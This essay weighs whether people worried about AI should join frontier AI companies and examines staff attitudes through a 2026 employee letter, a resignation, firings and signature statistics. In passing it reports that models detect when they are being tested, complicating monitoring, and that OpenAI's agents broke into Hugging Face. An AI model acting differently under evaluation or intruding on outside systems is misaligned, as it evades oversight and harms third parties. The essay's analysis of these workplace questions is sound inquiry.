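People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Some say a worried person should decline, because the work brings the danger closer and lends the company a reputation for responsibility. Physicists who refused missile defence money made a similar argument about lending their names to the programme. Others say the company will fill the post anyway, perhaps with somebody less careful, and that if every worried person stays away, only people who aren't worried will make the decisions. They argue that a cautious employee can test systems before release, push for delay and notice problems that outsiders never hear about.

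Which choice does more good depends partly on how replaceable the person is and how much influence staff have. Suppose that a newcomer's technical work would add 100 units of risk. If the newcomer refuses, the company gets a share *r* of that work from somebody else. If the newcomer joins, their influence removes *I* units of risk that the replacement would have left in place. Joining then reduces the total risk if

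*I* > 100 × (1 − *r*)

With invented values, the net reduction in risk from joining is:

| | Little influence (*I* = 2) | More influence (*I* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Company replaces 95% of the work | −3 | 15 |
| Company replaces 70% of the work | −28 | −10 |

Joining reduces risk only in the top right, where the newcomer is easy to replace and has real influence. But small changes can reverse this result. If the company could replace 99% of the newcomer's work, joining with little influence would reduce risk by 1 unit instead of raising it by 3.

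The top right, where someone is easy to replace but has influence inside the company, may also be rare. Junior staff are easy to replace, but few companies let them decide when to release a model. Senior researchers have more influence, but the company would lose more technical work without them. In a weak job market, the average graduate is probably almost fully replaceable, perhaps by AI if it can do the coding. Refusing a job therefore has less effect, but the graduate would also have little influence after taking it.

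The added risk also depends on the job. Somebody who joins a safety team may add far fewer than 100 units, though safety work can also make a product easier to sell. The comparison should include what the person would do otherwise. If an outside job evaluating AI models would remove 20 units of risk, joining the company reduces risk more only if it would remove more than 20.

The replacement argument becomes weaker when many people act on it. If a company has 100 vacancies and 120 qualified applicants, 40 of whom are worried about AI, any one of the 40 can correctly say that refusing would leave no post empty. But if all 40 refuse, 20 posts stay empty unless the company lowers its standards or recruits elsewhere. David Parnas reasoned similarly when he left the missile defence panel. This is a good argument for organising a joint refusal, but it gives an individual little guidance when nobody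 else has agreed to refuse.

Neither side has good measurements of *r* or *I*, and people have a motive to choose convenient values. Someone with a generous offer from a frontier company may overestimate how much good they could do there, while someone with no offer gives up nothing by refusing. An applicant could guard against this by writing down what they expect to influence and what would make them leave before they accept. Even a fair initial estimate of influence holds only if the newcomer remains cautious after years of working there.

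## What happens to attitudes inside AI companies?

No frontier AI company seems to have published a survey of its staff's views on AI risk, so outsiders rely on what employees sign, post and say when they leave. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees signed a letter, and in September one researcher's resignation led several colleagues to describe their own fears in public. People who speak out may not be typical of the staff, but new employees hear more from them than from colleagues who keep quiet.

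### What the July letter asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which would let AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, yet each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

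The workers wanted the option of slowing down later. They didn't promise to stop work or ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the lab employees' open letter and thinks its careful wording made it easier to sign. The letter refers to "pacing" rather than pausing and doesn't mention extinction. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk on existential risk, found it too soft. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of models breaking out of test environments, while some signers meant machines that replace humanity.

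On the first day, 70 signers added public comments, which show how much disagreement the wording could accommodate:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.
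- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

A signature is therefore a poor measure of someone's risk attitude. Hadfield and Edwards-Appell work for the same company and signed the same sentence, but they might answer a survey about extinction very differently.

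### Who signed

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took headcounts from LinkedIn the same day, which allow a rough estimate of each company's share:

| Employer | First-day signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
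|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Unknown |

LinkedIn counts are imprecise, because some people don't have a profile and others forget to update theirs. Google's share is probably too high, since at least one signer worked for Google Cloud rather than DeepMind. The signers included recruiters, salespeople, a labour economist and a content producer as well as researchers.

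Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. They may have been more worried, but their chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders had signed, which would have made signing feel safe. The organisers may also have reached more people at Anthropic. By September the total had grown only to about 1,400, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, so roughly four-fifths of those signers were on the list by the end of the first day. The organisers must have collected most of the names privately before publishing the letter, and many employees who hadn't signed may not have heard about it in time. But few of them signed afterwards, when the letter was widely known in the industry.

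Most people who signed the letter sacrificed even less than the physicists who pledged to refuse missile defence money. They gave up no funding, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of their employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, officially endorsed the letter. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. The list shows only where they worked, so their reasons are unknown, but they may have been worried about their managers, future employers or strangers on the internet.

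Some signers hoped the letter would change what their colleagues believed about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people at every company could see that the others also wanted to slow down. The landlords had the same problem of misjudging their peers, and a public list of signers is a sensible remedy.

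According to Bicchieri, though, a norm also depends on people believing that others follow it. A new employee could learn from the letter that some powerful colleagues want the option to slow down, but wouldn't see anyone holding back, because signing didn't require anyone to.

### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously spent a longer period at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post soon passed 150 million views.

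*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, Anthropic's staff believed that no rival would be as responsible, so their best chance was to build the technology themselves. If Coxon is right, a recruit who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic could become more worried and still do much the same work. But this is one man's comparison, and he had known one of the companies only briefly.

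Coxon was more measured when talking to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead people to cut corners. He also said that models now detected when they were being tested, which had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He finally quit because of the difficulty of monitoring these models combined with the race.

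Colleagues then stated their own fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Julie Steele, on OpenAI's safety team, said, speaking for herself, that the industry needed to slow down.

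Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with an AI Impacts survey in which researchers gave a median of 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming because it was for everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question set no deadline and covered outcomes short of extinction.

His "we" is harder to interpret, because people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both earnestly believe that AI *could* kill everyone. Hubinger gave 10% as his own estimate, and nobody has published a figure for the company.

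Coxon's post probably did not change the minds of the colleagues who supported him, since Hubinger, Marks and Steele had all signed the July letter under their own names six weeks earlier, as had Coxon. The post may have strengthened their views, but it mainly seems to have given them an occasion to say publicly what they already thought. None of the three resigned in support, but Coxon hadn't clearly asked them to. He had urged researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than put their heads down.

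### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This is surprising, because AI Impacts found that researchers with long careers were, if anything, slightly less pessimistic than others. But Marks could still be right, because rank inside a frontier company differs from years in the field.

Nobody has tested the remark. Chief scientists and founders signed the July letter, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names did. But he suspects that the organisers focused on senior people, which would produce the same result even if junior staff were just as worried.

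If Marks is right, senior staff might be more worried because they know more, because worried people were more likely to reach senior positions, or because junior staff are less free to admit their worries. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone is promoted:

| Explanation | What promotion would change |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Private worry rises as the person sees more |
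| Selection | Nothing, because the people who rise were already more worried |
| Freedom to speak | Only what the person is willing to say |

Senior staff presumably hear about unreleased models, security incidents and company plans before others do. Some comments on the July letter suggest that inside knowledge affects attitudes. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, still called the recent pace "a shock".

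But junior staff can learn many of the same things by doing their jobs. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, described giving Claude high-level instructions and letting it run the experiments. Within four months of joining the company, Coxon noticed that models recognised tests. Insiders are more worried than the public, and managers are more worried than their teams. Knowledge may therefore explain the first difference better than the second.

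Selection could easily produce the pattern at Anthropic, because the company has grown fast. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* gives a headcount of 300, up from 85 at the start of the same year, apparently 2023. Even if all 300 stayed, they would make up only about 5% of the staff listed on LinkedIn in July 2026. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and promoted their new company as more safety-minded than OpenAI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). People who joined a small company with that reputation were probably more worried, on average, than people who joined one preparing for a very large stock market listing. The early recruits have also had the most time to be promoted. Worry would then rise with rank even if nobody had changed their mind.

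Freedom to speak must affect what the public hears, because a team leader with savings and an international reputation can risk angering a manager more easily than someone in a first job can. But Marks presumably based his remark partly on private conversations, where junior staff would have less reason to hide their fears. At Anthropic, ambitious newcomers might even feel some pressure to sound worried, since Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

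Selection seems the most likely main cause at Anthropic, with knowledge adding to it. But Marks was writing about AI developers in general, and it is less clear why the same pattern would hold at other companies. A company could find out the cause by surveying recruits anonymously in their first week and again after each promotion.

### Shares, rivals and the mission

Employees have strong financial reasons to stay, whatever they believe. According to Coxon, Anthropic staff must stay for six months before their shares become theirs to keep. He left two months too early and got none. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November, valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, so even a small grant of shares could be worth a great deal.

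Share ownership affects newcomers and veterans differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recruit has been promised $500,000 in shares after six months at the company but wants to leave after four. Staying two more months would earn the recruit $250,000 a month on top of salary. A colleague whose shares vested years ago gives up much less by leaving, and may have enough money never to work again. As Mills notes, other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. Counting resignations would therefore understate the doubts of recent recruits.

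Owning shares gives employees only a weak reason not to sign a letter calling for a slowdown. An employee might expect a binding slowdown to cut the value of their shares by a third, but one more signature hardly changes the chance of a slowdown. They can also sign without giving up their job or shares.

Competition gives staff a non-financial reason to carry on. The Trump administration has told them much the same thing as their managers have. In the week Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Coxon thought his colleagues sometimes exaggerated the threat from both OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead.

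New employees can also compare what their leaders say with what the company does. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki's position was consistent, because he wanted binding rules for every company as well as voluntary steps. OpenAI had also paused parts of its development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Still, a recruit could reasonably conclude that a good employee worries about the race but continues to take part in it.

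Anthropic's plans send a similarly mixed message. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October prospectus for investors to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. On his reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But in the letter he signed in July, Amodei asked for the power to slow down exactly this kind of work.

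Anthropic's mission links employees' worry about AI to their work building it. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who believes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals will expect the danger to grow if Anthropic falls behind. Like Livermore's weapons designers, they can then treat the danger as a reason to keep building, and becoming more worried may make them work harder.

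Employees' attitudes might also come to affect how Anthropic is governed. An independent trust chooses most of the company's directors, and the company planned to give employees a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the opinions of the thousands of people Anthropic has recently hired, who will own stock in the company, could affect who controls it.

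### The risk of speaking

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

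The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule about sensitive information while trying to report a real danger. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was. All three had signed the July letter by name, and Wang had written that "we need to have a real slowdown option". But OpenAI had endorsed the letter and Pachocki had signed it too, so there is no good reason to think the three lost their jobs for signing.

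Most new employees can't see the evidence either, but they still have to decide how to behave. Someone who finds a worrying result might now ask a lawyer before showing it to an outside evaluator, or decide not to show it at all. If OpenAI's account is correct, some of that caution is legitimate, because people could use the details of a security flaw to do harm. But outside evaluation would be harder if employees became too nervous to answer ordinary questions.

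A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, could help show how common this nervousness is. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer anonymously. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how companies handle concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI has promised a report, but the survey's page gives no results.

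The results, when available, will need careful interpretation because people who have had trouble raising a concern are more likely to spend 15 minutes describing it. AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, and participants don't have to name their employer. The privacy promises may also put off some of the most cautious people, because AIWI tells participants that it collects no metadata but says elsewhere on the page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors.

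### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think the fears help the companies whose employees express them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing" before the stock market listing. The marketing theory is that a product capable of killing everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, and therefore worth investing in. Another version of the criticism is that leading companies want rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

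Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. This is a good reason to doubt a company's endorsement of the July letter, which asked for tools that didn't exist yet, but it is weaker evidence about employees, who don't usually direct the lobbying.

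Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, dismissed the idea of hidden motives, writing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He can judge their sincerity better than a stranger can, though he would naturally think well of his friends.

Coxon's choice is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he gave up his Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so he seems unlikely to have been trying to raise the value of those shares. The warnings also caused trouble for Anthropic when David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called for its listing to be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

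Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus and thought the company was playing the danger down. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies stoke fear as marketing, since Anthropic might be expected to emphasize extinction to investors if doing so sold shares. The simplest explanation is that many employees are sincerely afraid and that their employers use those fears when it suits them.

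### Or a closed culture?

Other sceptics accept that the staff are sincere but think they have talked one another into their fears. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", though his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has often criticised the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

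The signatures offer some support for the idea that workplace culture matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both have extremely capable models, so their staff see many of the same advances, yet Anthropic's were three times as likely to sign. Recruitment or its leaders' example could also explain the difference, but access to powerful AI can't explain much of it. A closed culture can't fully explain the fear, however, because some people outside the companies share it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, called 10% a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction.

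A closed culture might also make people calmer. Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. A recruit might be horrified to hear the number in the first week and repeat it over lunch a year later without feeling much. Hugh Gusterson's nightmares about nuclear war similarly faded while he lived among weapons designers. A survey that asked only for probabilities would miss this change, because the recruit's estimate could stay at 10%.

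### What is known about new hires

Most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now recent hires. Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown to about 950 people, according to Contrary Research. Based on that figure and the LinkedIn count, at least 83% of Anthropic's staff in July 2026 had joined in the previous 20 months or so. OpenAI had 770 employees around late 2023, so at least 93% of its staff had joined since then.

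Even if all 533 people who signed the letter on the first day had joined Anthropic after November 2024, they would be only about 12% of the roughly 4,600 people hired since then. The true share of newer employees who signed that day is lower, because several of the signers were founders. Those who didn't sign may have been opposed, indifferent, too busy or unaware of the letter.

Many of these people also had experience as scientists or engineers before joining the company. Amodei said that Anthropic had concentrated on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". Coxon was new to Anthropic but had spent years at OpenAI, and he may have formed his views there or earlier. A graduate in a first job might be easier to influence, and would have less money and fewer contacts to fall back on after a public resignation.

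The July list could provide the first real figures on how long signers had worked at their companies. Many of the 867 people on it have public profiles that give the month they joined. A researcher could compare their starting dates with those of colleagues who didn't sign, and separate first jobs from moves between companies.
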